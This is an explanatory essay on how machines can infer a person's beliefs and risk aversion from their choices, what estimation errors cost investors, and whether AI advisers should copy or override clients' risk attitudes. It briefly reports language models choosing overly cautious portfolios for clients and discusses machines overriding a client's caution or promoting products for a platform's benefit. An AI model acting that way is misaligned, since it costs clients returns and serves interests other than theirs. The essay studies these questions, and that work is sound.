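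Stability separated the utility curve from the probability weights in these data, but it couldn't separate the weights from mistaken beliefs. The same limit applies to investments. If an investor holds both stocks and property, halving risk aversion (γ) and both expected returns leaves both holdings unchanged. The machine needs at least one choice where the person's beliefs are known.

The assumption is also easier to accept for three insurance policies from one company than for insurance and skiing, because Frey and colleagues found that risk-taking varies a lot between areas of life.

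### Working backwards from known stakes

When we know what a person wants, we can sometimes infer what they believe from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players, who must decide where to aim each serve. The researchers treated winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0, and inferred how the servers thought each direction would affect their chance of winning.

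With only two possible results, anyone who wants to win prefers the higher chance of winning, however cautious they are. The server's choice therefore depends on their beliefs and not on their attitude to risk. But a single serve shows only which direction the player thought better, not by how much, so the researchers also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take.

The method fails if something else is at stake, such as a player's energy for the next game. It would also fail for the three investors, because half of their wealth already depends on whether stocks do badly. All three would pay the same 64 cents for a ticket that pays out if stocks do badly.

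### When a dollar is worth more in some events than in others

Inferring beliefs from bets is harder still if the event changes how much money matters to the person, as with Anna's life insurance. Tsakas gives the example of a man paralysed by a neurological illness, whose wife may value money more if he recovers. In the 2023 version of the paper, Tsakas supposes that she is neutral about risk and doesn't mind whether she buys a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, this implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery, but if a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, it implies 82%.

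Tsakas's solution is to have the wife bet on a proxy instead, in this case the treatment her husband receives in a trial. He has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug and otherwise receives a placebo. She knows this but doesn't know which he received. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Her bets on the treatment can therefore reveal her beliefs, as long as each bet counts in only one state of his health.

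Suppose that she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that yields a dollar if he had the drug, with her money back unless he recovers. For a similar ticket that counts only if he stays paralysed, she will pay 20 cents. Her overall chance of his recovery, R, must then satisfy

0.6 × R + 0.2 × (1 − R) = 0.5

because she knows that the chance of the drug is 50%. This makes R 75%. The other 40% of recoveries would follow the placebo, so her chance of recovery with the placebo is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 60%. This is also what she would believe if there were no trial.

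The method still needs an assumption, but it is easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally in both cases. The method fails if the drug has side effects she would mind, or if she thinks it does nothing. Tsakas argues that a suitable proxy almost always exists. For an investor, it might be an analyst's sealed forecast, which is related to how stocks perform but doesn't affect the value of a dollar once the investor knows how they did. However, few clients would have the patience for such bets.

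The economist Jacques Drèze proposed an older solution in 1961 that applies to people who can influence the event. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to someone if event A happens, and they can set the chance of A at 20% or 60% without any effort. They will choose whichever chance favours the outcome that leaves them better off. If they choose 60%, they will give up to $3 of what they would receive without A for an extra dollar with A, compared with only 50 cents if they choose 20%.

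An observer who varies the payments will see this rate jump when the payment without A is twice the payment with A. The two outcomes must be equally good at that point, so a dollar is worth twice as much with A. Dividing the two rates by 2 gives odds of 1.5 and 0.25, or chances of 60% and 20%. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) proves a general version for people who can influence events without effort or expense and in enough different ways. Ordinary investors can't influence the stock market, so this method would not help with them.

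Baccelli also shows that choices can show the same kind of jump without influence. Someone who has no single probability in mind, and judges each bet by the worst probability in a range, also changes the probability they use when a different outcome becomes the better one. *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, by Mononen, gives an extreme case, in which someone buying health insurance considers every possible chance of injury. They buy enough cover to be equally well off whether or not they are injured. If this leaves them with $70,000 after an injury and $48,000 otherwise, then having $70,000 when injured must be as good for them as having $48,000 when uninjured.

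Mononen proves that beliefs and state-dependent utilities can be identified in many such models, provided that the person is uncertain about the relative chances of all the states that matter to them. The impossibility is a special feature of expected utility. A machine can't count on Mononen's result, because its client may well be an expected utility maximiser. Baccelli also points out that a range of probabilities inferred from choices seems to combine what a person believes with how much they dislike uncertainty. So even where Mononen's result applies, the machine could compare how much money is worth to the client in different states, but it would still have trouble separating pessimism from caution.

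### How much a realistic number of choices can show

Most of these results describe what a machine could learn from unlimited or error-free data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tests how much a machine can learn from a realistic number of choices by simulating decision makers who follow the softmax rule and trying to recover their beliefs, their utilities and how consistently they choose the better option.

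When the simulated choices involved only events with unknown odds, the method recovered consistency well but barely separated beliefs from utilities. This is because a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. A standard check on the estimates did not reveal the problem, because a very wide range of plausible values can still contain the true value as often as it should.

Adding lotteries with known odds should make it possible to separate risk attitude from belief. Helzner proves that choices among these lotteries identify a person's utilities if the lotteries are varied enough, and the 15 lotteries in the simulation met this condition. But with the total number of choices held fixed, including known-odds choices narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

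Known-odds bets can still be useful. Andersen and colleagues obtained fairly precise estimates from them, but did so by pooling the choices of 140 people and assuming a simple form for the utility function. Helzner's lotteries were also not designed to be as informative as possible, and the paper leaves better designs to later work.

The design can make a large difference to how many answers a machine needs. Suppose the machine knows its client's γ is either 1.5 or 3, and offers a choice between a sure $70,000 and the coin flip between $50,000 and $150,000. A client with a γ of 1.5 should take the coin flip, and one with a γ of 3 should take the sure sum. If clients choose as they should 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the machine needs 15 answers to identify γ correctly 95% of the time. If they choose as they should only 55% of the time, it needs about 270.

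## What does it cost a person when a machine acts on the wrong risk attitude?

Whether 270 questions are worth asking depends on what a wrong estimate would cost the client. In the portfolio example we can calculate this cost. Suppose that the client's true coefficient is γ and the machine uses a different number, g. It buys the share of stocks that would suit an investor with a coefficient of g, which is μ / (gσ²). The client's own best share is μ / (γσ²), so the machine holds γ/g times as much in stocks as it should. Putting this share into the formula for V gives

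V = [2(γ/g) − (γ/g)²] × μ² / (2γσ²)

The last factor is the value of the client's best portfolio, and so the most they can gain from investing in stocks at all. Comparing it with V gives the welfare loss:

fraction of the possible gain lost = (γ/g − 1)²

The table applies this to an investor with a γ of 3, whose possible gain is 1.5% of wealth a year.

| γ the machine uses | Share in stocks | Fraction of the gain lost | Value to the investor, per year |
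|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150% | 400% | −4.5% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 1.13% |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 25% | 1.13% |
| 9 | 17% | 44% | 0.83% |

If a machine estimates an investor's risk aversion, γ, at twice its true value, the investor loses a quarter of the gain from holding stocks. If it estimates γ at half its true value, the investor loses the whole gain and might as well have kept everything in the safe asset. If it estimates γ at a third of its true value, it borrows to buy more stocks, and the investor would have been much better off holding none.

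The asymmetry arises because the share is inversely proportional to g. Holding 25 points too much in stocks costs as much as holding 25 points too little, but halving g adds 50 points to this investor's share, while doubling it removes only 25. An overly cautious machine can at worst buy no stocks and forgo the whole gain, whereas the loss from an overly bold machine has no limit if it can borrow.

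Small errors cost the investor very little, because V hardly changes near its highest point. If the machine's estimate is 10% too high or too low, the investor loses about 1% of the gain, which is less than 0.02% of wealth a year. Large errors like those described in earlier sections cost much more. A machine that inferred a γ of 18 from a refused $100 bet would lose this investor 69% of the gain, and one that inferred a γ of 426 from insurance deductibles would lose them 99%.

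### The pessimist and the optimist

A machine that assumes everyone expects a 6% excess return infers a risk aversion (γ) of 3 for the pessimist, the realist and the optimist alike. If 6% is the best forecast, the pessimist, whose true γ is 1.5, could gain up to 3% a year by holding only stocks. The optimist, whose true γ is 4.5, could gain up to 1% a year by holding a third in stocks. If the machine invests for them using γ = 3, each loses a quarter of that gain, or 0.75% of wealth a year for the pessimist and 0.25% for the optimist.

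On savings of $100,000, these losses come to $750 and $250 a year. Over 20 years they compound to about 14% and 5% of final wealth, though neither investor has lost anything by their own forecasts.

These figures are certainty equivalents, so they are smaller than the difference in average returns. The pessimist's portfolio earns 3 percentage points a year less on average than an all-stock portfolio. But its yearly swings are half as large, and even someone with a γ of 1.5 values that reduction at 2.25 points.

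In the portfolio formula, lower risk makes up for part of the return a cautious investor gives up, so counting only the missing return overstates the cost of caution. According to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, relying on general-purpose AI could cost an investor as much as £42,000 in returns over two decades on each £100,000 invested. The study asked nine language models and 190 professional advisers to choose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did, but these choices reduced long-term volatility only slightly, so the clients would have got little in exchange for the lost returns. An adviser may have a duty to lean towards caution, but doing so can still leave the client worse off.

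### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the machine can adjust the portfolio continuously, selling stocks as they fall, so the client never loses everything. Real machines can't rely on this. As an earlier section showed, a γ of 3 and a γ of 0.26 can fit the same choices equally well under the softmax rule. If the client's γ were 3 and the machine picked 0.26, it would hold nearly six times the client's savings in stocks. A fall of about 17% would then take all of those savings. With normally distributed returns and no adjustment during the year, that would happen in roughly one year in eight. Under the power utility function, someone with a γ of 1 or more would refuse any gamble with any chance, however small, of leaving them with nothing. The formula therefore understates the harm to this client, because it gives a large but finite loss.

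A loss can do irreversible harm well before it ruins the client. Suppose a client has $100,000 and needs $80,000 in a year for an operation. Ignoring interest, the chance of falling short is about 1% with half the money in stocks and about 10% with all of it. If the client's γ is 3, the formula puts the loss from moving from half to all stocks at 1.5% of wealth, because it treats $79,000 as only slightly worse than $80,000. A machine that has been too cautious can buy more stocks later, although the client won't get back the gains they missed, but no later change to the portfolio can make up for a missed operation.

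A ban on borrowing limits the damage from a very low estimate of γ. In the worst case, the investor with a γ of 3 then gains nothing, instead of losing 4.5% a year or more. But an investor with a γ of 6 who ends up holding only stocks is still worse off by 6% a year than if they had not invested.

### Choosing a portfolio while γ is uncertain

Suppose the machine knows that its client is either the pessimist, with a γ of 1.5, or the optimist, with a γ of 4.5, and considers both equally likely. It also knows that 6% is the right forecast. If it wants the highest expected welfare, it averages V over the two cases:

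average V = wμ − ½ × [(1.5 + 4.5) / 2] × σ²w²

This is the portfolio's value to someone with a γ of 3, so the machine should use the mean and hold 50%. The average loss is then 0.5% of wealth a year, halfway between 0.75% and 0.25%.

The machine might instead want to limit its worst mistake. A common way to do this is to minimise the largest regret, measured against the client's best portfolio. The regrets are

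if γ is 1.5: 0.03 × (1 − w)²

if γ is 4.5: 0.09 × (w − ⅓)²

The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at a share of about 58%. This share corresponds to a γ of 2.6, the geometric mean of 1.5 and 4.5.

Other rules that sound sensible do worse here, as the table shows.

| Rule | Share in stocks | Loss if γ is 1.5 | Loss if γ is 4.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected welfare | 50% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
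| Smallest largest regret | 58% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| Highest welfare in the worst case | 33% | 1.33% | 0 | 0.67% |
| Average of the two ideal shares | 67% | 0.33% | 1.00% | 0.67% |

Maximising welfare in the worst case means treating each client as the most cautious person they could be, because any given portfolio is worth less to a more cautious person. Minimising regret also counts what a bolder client would miss out on. Compared with maximising expected welfare, it leads to more stocks in this example, reduces the largest possible loss from 0.75% to 0.54%, and raises the average loss by only 0.04 percentage points.

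The answer also depends on how the machine measures loss. In the table, a dollar of loss counts the same whoever bears it. If the machine instead minimized the average fraction of possible gain that each client loses, it would hold 40%, because the optimist has less to gain.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also proposes minimising the worst loss, but for inferred rewards in general. The paper points out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one, with no guarantee that this works well and no estimate of how badly it might go. Its robust approach starts from how the machine will use the reward, such as to plan in a new environment or to predict which of two plans a person prefers. For each possible decision, it finds the largest loss under any reward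 in the feasible set, then chooses the decision for which that loss is smallest.

They call that lowest figure the uninformativeness of the data for the task. Earlier researchers checked only whether all the candidates would lead to equally good decisions, but uninformativeness also measures how much is at stake when they don't. The investor who chose the middle of three funds revealed only that their γ lies between 2.4 and 4. If the machine can now choose any share, it minimises the largest regret by holding about 48%, and the regret is then at most 0.1% of wealth a year. So the data are nearly good enough for this decision, even though they leave γ quite uncertain.

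In some tasks the robust answer lies outside the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli describe as counterintuitive. This is also true of the 58% share, which is ideal for someone with a γ of 2.6, a value the machine has ruled out for its client.

Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst loss because they assume the machine has only a list of candidates that fit, with no probabilities for them. The most extreme candidates then determine the answer. If the machine added a γ of 426 to the list, minimising the largest regret would cut the share from 58% to about 6%. Maximising expected welfare is also sensitive to extreme candidates. Giving a γ of 426 a 1% chance raises the mean γ to about 7.2 and cuts the share from 50% to 21%, because anyone with such a γ would be enormously worse off owning stocks. Using either rule therefore requires a good reason to exclude implausible candidates, and choices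 alone may not provide one.

Even the best decision can leave the worst possible loss too large. Lazzati and Metelli say the machine must then gather more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

### When is it worth asking?

Answering a question takes the client's time once, but a better estimate helps them for as long as the machine manages their money. In the example, learning for certain whether γ is 1.5 or 4.5 would save the client 0.5% of wealth a year on average. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, one answer saves 0.06% a year and five independent answers save 0.24%. On an account of $37,500, that is about $23 and $89 a year. If each question takes an hour that the client values at $30, one question pays for itself in about 15 months and five in about 20. The investor with a γ between 2.4 and 4 could save at most about $36 a year on an account of this size, so questioning them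 is hardly worthwhile.

In *Robo-advising* (2019), Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues built an early system around this trade-off. Each month their robo-adviser either invests on its current estimate of the client's risk aversion or has the client choose a portfolio. The account size and hourly cost above are theirs, based on the average balance at Betterment, a large robo-adviser, and the median US household income. They assumed that choosing a portfolio takes an hour, so each choice costs the client 0.08% of the account.

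The market in their model moves between states of low, medium and high volatility, and the client may have a different risk aversion in each. The client also makes mistakes. Whenever the robo-adviser asks, they choose the portfolio that would suit someone whose coefficient differs from their own by a random amount. They are right on average, but in the main simulations the error can be as large as 3, on a scale from 2.2 to 8.3. (These coefficients are half of γ as the portfolio formula defines it.) The robo-adviser's procedure is simple:

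1. In each market state, ask the client to choose a portfolio the first few times.
2. Work out which coefficient would make each choice the best one, and average these coefficients.
3. After enough answers, stop asking in that state and invest according to the average.

Averaging the coefficients rather than the portfolios matters for the same reason as in the table above, where the share for the average γ did better than the average of the ideal shares.

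With five requests per market state, the simulated robo-adviser did nearly as well within two years as one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. Asking more often lowered the client's welfare at first and raised it later. The robo-adviser also did better than clients who chose a portfolio every month on their own, partly because those clients paid the 0.08% each time. It still did better when choosing was free, because it averaged out mistakes that the clients kept making.

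Five requests are far fewer than the general bounds that Alsabah and colleagues prove would suggest. One of them needs about 24,800 answers in each state to guarantee 95% certainty of finding the right coefficient to the nearest 0.1. They attribute the difference to such bounds covering the worst case. The loss formula suggests another reason, that the client doesn't need such precision. The average of five answers is typically off by about 0.8, and a client with a coefficient of 5 loses only about 3% of the possible gain from that error.

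The results depend on the client being right on average and agreeing with the robo-adviser about the market. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always points the same way. If the pessimist used this system, every answer would make them seem more cautious than they are, and the robo-adviser would settle on the wrong coefficient. Alsabah and colleagues let risk aversion vary with the market because investors tend to take more risk after good years, but those investors may have become more optimistic instead. The robo-adviser also stops questioning the client in a state after five answers, so it would miss a later change in the client's attitude.

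Later systems collect different information from clients. In *PreFER* (2026), the robo-adviser proposes an investment based on its current estimate of γ, the client scores it, and the robo-adviser uses the score to update the estimate. Scoring a proposal probably takes less effort than putting together a portfolio. The robo-adviser also shows the client which market forecasts it is using, which would help with the pessimist if they accept those forecasts when they score. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) presents a method for clients who return repeatedly. The method adapts its questions to earlier answers and learns a utility function instead of a single coefficient. Some questions also take much less than an hour, such as the clarifying question that Bakshi and colleagues tested, which takes the client a few seconds.

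### Delegating to a machine that knows more

A client might reasonably accept a machine with the wrong γ if it is better than they are at something else. People already hand over decisions on these terms to financial advisers, whose fees they would prefer not to pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this makes sense. The person delegating (the principal) has to weigh how far the agent's values differ from their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what options and situations it has access to (its reach). Earlier economic models of delegation assumed that the principal knows how the agent's values differ, but Herrmann and colleagues let the principal be uncertain about both values and beliefs.

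A machine with the correct forecast can invest better for the pessimist than they would themselves, even if it gets their γ wrong. The pessimist's true γ is 1.5. Investing on their own, they hold 50% and lose 0.75% of wealth a year, judged by the correct forecast. A machine that has the correct forecast but takes their γ to be 2 holds 75%, and they lose only 0.19%. They are better off delegating to any machine with that forecast whose estimate of γ is between 1 and 3. At exactly 3, the machine holds the same portfolio the pessimist would, so delegating makes no difference.

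Delegating every possible decision is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should do so only if they would come to agree with the agent's preferences on learning exactly what it believes and wants. A small error in γ is enough to violate this condition. In the earlier example with a sure $70,000, a machine with a γ of 2 took a gamble that a client with a γ of 3 would have turned down. That client might sensibly let the machine run their pension but not make that choice.

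Within a limited set of decisions, a principal can benefit from delegating even when they and the agent would still disagree. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who thinks the chance of rain is 50% will be offered a bet on rain at an unknown price. The agent will say the chance is either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too timid, and that it will certainly rain if the agent says 60% and certainly stay dry if the agent says 40%. If the agent says 60% and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 90 cents, the agent will turn it down, though the principal would want to buy it. Even so, the principal does at least as well by delegating at every price. At 90 cents, for example, they would also have turned the ticket down without the agent.

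Giving a machine more options can make delegating to it more or less attractive. A machine that can trade in more markets may find better investments, but one that can borrow can also do far more harm if it underestimates γ. The theory treats both the person and the machine as expected utility maximisers with definite beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks.

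A machine can improve an investor's diversification without knowing their risk aversion, γ. Suppose an investor with a γ of 3 picks a handful of stocks that return as much on average as the whole market but have a volatility of 30% instead of 20%. Their best choice is to put 22% of their wealth in these stocks, which is worth 0.67% of wealth a year to them. Putting the best share in a fund that holds the whole market would be worth 1.5%. A machine that moves them into the fund, and uses its estimate of γ to decide how much to invest, leaves them better off if the estimate is between about 1.8 and 11.

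Economists measure the cost of poor diversification by return loss, the expected return an investor gives up at their present level of risk. The stock picker's portfolio earns an average of 1.33% a year above the safe rate. Holding a third of their money in the fund would produce the same yearly swings and earn 2% above the safe rate, so the return loss is 0.67 percentage points.

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) measured how return loss changed when real investors started using an AI assistant. A US wealth-management platform introduced the assistant, based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. The platform's records link investors' conversations with the assistant to the trades they then made. Investors began using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes among those who had started with changes among those who had not. Index funds' share of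 purchases, relative to individual stocks, rose by 7.6 percentage points. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the investors with the least diversified portfolios. The average improvement lies between the 0.25% and 0.75% that the optimist and the pessimist lose through a wrong γ.

Investors who start using an assistant might have been about to buy index funds anyway. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a change at a wealth-management platform that helps to rule this out. In December 2025 the platform rewrote the instructions that the assistant receives before every question, to encourage it to name specific investments, and in January it reversed the change. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points and then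 fell by 8. This is strong evidence that the advice itself changed what people bought. However, people who join a wealth-management platform may be more willing than most to act on such advice.

The improvement did not depend on the assistant knowing how much risk each investor wanted. Gupta reports that investors were more likely to follow answers that referred to their holdings, but that information about their preferences had no detectable effect. Return loss compares portfolios at the same level of risk, so an investor could reduce it and still hold far too much or too little in stocks.

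The episode with the standing instructions also shows how much influence a platform has over its users. Guhling and Herweg (2026) report that financial institutions increasingly offer customers their own AI assistants, and cite a survey in which 43% of 836 UK retail investors said they would use AI to help choose investments. If a bank's assistant promoted a fund because the fund earned the bank higher fees, customers who followed the advice would be delegating to an agent whose values differ from theirs, perhaps without being able to tell.

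Gupta worries that models give everyone the same advice. More than half of the assistant's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund that covers the whole US stock market. This is fairly harmless as far as attitudes to risk are concerned, because in the portfolio example every investor should own the same fund and only the amount should differ.

That amount does depend on things other than attitude. *AI Financial Advice* asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lifetime effects of following its answers. The advice would have moved people towards diversified funds, larger savings and fewer stocks as they aged, much as economic theory recommends. But the recommended share in stocks differed between men and women, and about two thirds of the difference came from how they worded their requests. If wording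 alone raises the realist's share from 50% to 75%, the realist loses 0.38% of wealth a year, nearly as much as better diversification saved the average investor in Baldinger's study.

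## Should a machine copy the risk attitude that choices reveal?

Suppose a machine has correctly inferred that its client, the realist, has a γ of 3 and wants half of their savings in stocks. Whether it should hold half in stocks depends on its role. A lawyer has to settle a case if the client insists, but a doctor need not order every test that an anxious patient asks for. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this contrast to AI agents. In their first model, the agent is a proxy that represents its user and should reproduce the user's attitude to risk. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for getting good results, and its developer sets or limits its attitude to risk.

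### A representative or a tool?

The proxy model suits a machine that acts in its user's name. If an assistant writes someone's emails and arranges their meetings, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI, other people will treat its decisions as the user's own. If it takes risks the user would never take, it misrepresents the user, who can reasonably deny responsibility for the result.

The tool model suits tasks in which users care mainly about the outcome and experts know more about how to reach it. Many people who save for retirement choose among a few ready-made portfolios instead of picking every investment. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite three model portfolios from Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The last two columns of the table apply the portfolio formula to these portfolios, treating bonds and cash as the safe asset and assuming that all three investors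 accept the 6% forecast.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Return per year | Largest loss | Investor who would choose it | Cost of not having the ideal share, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14% | Optimist (ideal share 33%) | 0.01% |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32% | Realist (ideal share 50%) | 0.06% |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44% | Pessimist (ideal share 100%) | 0.12% |

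A machine that copied each investor's risk attitude exactly would be worth at most $120 a year more to them, on savings of $100,000, than this menu of three options. For investors like these, the financial gain alone can't justify exact copying.

Many arrangements lie between the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, in order of increasing control by the developer:

1. The machine copies the user's attitude completely.
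2. It copies the user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default and moves part of the way towards the user.
4. It adopts the attitude typical of the user's demographic group.
5. The user picks from a menu of machines with fixed attitudes.
6. The developer fixes an attitude for each kind of task, such as a more cautious one for investing than for booking restaurants.
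7. The developer fixes one attitude for everything.

Limits on copying a person's risk attitude matter most when other people share the risk. Someone who hates being late might want a self-driving car to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time. A car that copied this attitude would endanger everyone else on the road.

### Which of a person's attitudes?

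A developer who wants a machine to copy its users' attitudes to risk still has to decide which attitudes to copy. Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The philosopher Johanna Thoma finds both answers sensible in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). The two answers conflict under expected utility theory, with some exceptions that Whelan discusses in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024).

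A machine could remove the conflict by accepting the single bet or by refusing the hundred. Expected utility theory rules out refusing the single bet while accepting the hundred, but gives no reason to prefer one correction to the other. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, makes the general point that inconsistency between choices doesn't by itself show which choice to change.

The colleague might instead have a linear utility function and weight probabilities by r(p) = p². By Thoma's calculation, the single bet is then worth −$25 to him and the hundred together about $4,005, and he would accept any package of three or more. Whether he should accept a single bet then depends on how he groups his bets. If he regards each one as part of the long series of small risks he will face in his life, he should accept it. Thoma sees this as a problem for theories that use such weights, because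 they were meant to explain why sensible people turn down small bets. It is also a reason for a machine that makes hundreds of small, independent decisions for one person to be almost risk neutral about each of them, even if the person would refuse any one on its own.

Rare decisions with high stakes are different, because nobody faces a hundred car crashes or a hundred chances to bet their house. But a company whose software runs in a million cars has to decide how all of them will behave in a crash.

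### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma uses "moral proxy problem" to mean the question of whom a machine acts for. The machine might act for a low-level agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as a developer or regulator who controls many machines at once.

In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in choosing the first, and she expects that many human coordinators would.

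A regulator might instead set one rule for a hundred such emergencies. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and if the emergencies are independent, the chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 1 in 2,300. Choosing the safe option every time now looks unreasonably cautious. Thoma concludes that a machine standing in for the individual coordinator should be able to be risk averse, while one standing in for the regulator should be risk neutral.

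The same thing happens with money. Suppose the realist has $100,000 and can take an even chance of losing $40,000 or gaining $60,000. The average gain is $10,000, but at γ = 3 they value the gamble the same as ending with $79,450 for certain, so they decline it and keep their $100,000. Now suppose a bank's machine can take this gamble for a thousand such clients, with a separate coin flip for each. Together they gain $10 million on average. They lose money as a group only if fewer than 400 of the flips succeed, which has a chance of about 1 in 10 billion.

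The usual way of building AI agents already favours the high-level answer, because developers specify a goal and train the machine to achieve as much of it as possible on average. Some research on machine ethics assumes the low-level answer. For example, from 2016 to 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website collected people's judgements about what a self-driving car should do in a single crash. If researchers collected judgements about single risky choices this way, Thoma would expect them to show some risk aversion.

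Thoma finds good reasons both for and against copying each user's attitude to risk. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a company or government that imposes one attitude on everyone takes over decisions that individuals used to make. Users also have to live with what their machines do, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a gamble they would have refused. But developers decide for many machines at once, which makes the overall results almost certain, and copying each user would mean ignoring those results. Luck also partly determines which cars ever get into an emergency, which counts against blaming the individual owner.

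Users also cannot settle the matter by agreeing on a common rule. The risks in these examples are independent, so a cautious user gains nothing when other people's machines become risk neutral. An agreement might work if each car's safety depended on how the others drove.

### Shared shocks and single losers

The bank is nearly certain to gain only if the coin flips are independent. If one flip decides the result for all thousand clients, the bank has an even chance of losing $40 million or gaining $60 million, and having many clients does not protect it. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two clients raises the chance that the group loses money from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 4, and adding more clients hardly reduces that chance.

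Stocks are much more like the single flip, because a crash hits every client who owns them. Machines can also create correlation by acting alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to flash crashes, sudden collapses in markets where automated traders dominate.

Even with independent flips, about 500 clients end with $60,000, and the group's gain does not help them. Judged by their own attitude to risk, all thousand clients were worse off by about $20,550 each as soon as the machine committed them to the gamble. That is a total loss of more than $20 million, although the bank would record a gain of about $10 million. If the clients agreed beforehand to share the results equally, each would almost certainly end with between $105,000 and $115,000, and even very cautious clients would want the machine to go ahead. So the bank has a good case for risk neutrality only if it pools the clients' gains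 and losses.

The rescue example does not have this problem. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second, and you don't know which of the four you will be. You have a 25% chance of rescue if the team always goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it always goes to the second. Since the only outcomes for you are rescue and death, you should prefer the higher chance however cautious you are. A risk-neutral rule about the number of lives saved can therefore suit cautious people.

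Medical treatments are more like the bank's gambles. In an example from *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022), a patient will lose two years of life with one treatment and has a 10% chance of losing 18 with another. Patients given the second lose 1.8 years on average. If 10,000 patients receive it, they will almost certainly lose fewer years in total than with the first, but about 1,000 of them will lose 18 years each. Health services face such choices when they decide what to fund. Thoma notes in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (2025) that standard cost-effectiveness analysis is risk neutral and ignores the population's attitudes to risk.

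A long horizon doesn't justify risk neutrality for a single investor either. An all-stock portfolio has about a 75% chance of being ahead of one that is half in stocks after 20 years, and a 93% chance after a century. The realist should still prefer to hold half in stocks, because the bad cases become worse as they become rarer, and at γ = 3 they outweigh the gains.

### Is caution a mistake?

A developer might override a client's caution on the grounds that it is an error. Some behavioural economists have proposed a way to do this, which Thoma calls CPT debiasing. They fit cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the later version of prospect theory, to a person's choices. They keep the utility function but discard the probability weights and the extra weight on losses, then recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

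The client whose utility is a straight line and whose weights follow r(p) = p² values an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 at $75,000. Debiasing removes the weights and leaves only the straight-line utility, so a machine that used that utility would value the gamble at $100,000 and turn down a sure $90,000 to take it.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Defenders of debiasing can reply that theirs is a mild form, means paternalism, which leaves a person's goals alone and corrects only how they pursue them, like redirecting a traveller who has misread a map.

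Thoma answers that a cautious person may have chosen a different but equally good way to pursue what they value. In her example, Cookie Monster values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of none or 100. His cousin values cookies the same way but prefers the gamble. Neither is irrational, and both can satisfy expected utility theory, since a curved utility function can represent Cookie Monster's caution. So even if expected utility is the right standard, it doesn't require people to be risk neutral about what they value. A machine that gambles on Cookie Monster's behalf therefore imposes a different attitude to risk on him, although his own was already reasonable.

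If someone's choices do violate expected utility theory, Thoma would correct them as little as possible, using the expected utility model that best fits them. The curve that best fits the client's $75,000 price has γ = 2. With that curve, the machine would accept the sure $90,000, as the client would. But it would still overvalue the smaller gamble from the first section, so even the minimal correction overrides some of the client's caution.

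Overriding a client's mistaken beliefs is easier to defend than overriding their attitude to risk. Moving the pessimist entirely into stocks gives them what they would choose with a better forecast, while the same move would override the realist's attitude to risk. But a machine can't distinguish the two clients by their portfolios alone.

The charge of paternalism is more serious if people care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine that a financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing they value if caution is only their strategy for getting money, but if they mind the risk itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit. Lara Buchak, who developed risk-weighted expected utility, treats risk attitudes as strategies for getting what people value, while Stefánsson and Bradley hold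 that people care about risk itself.

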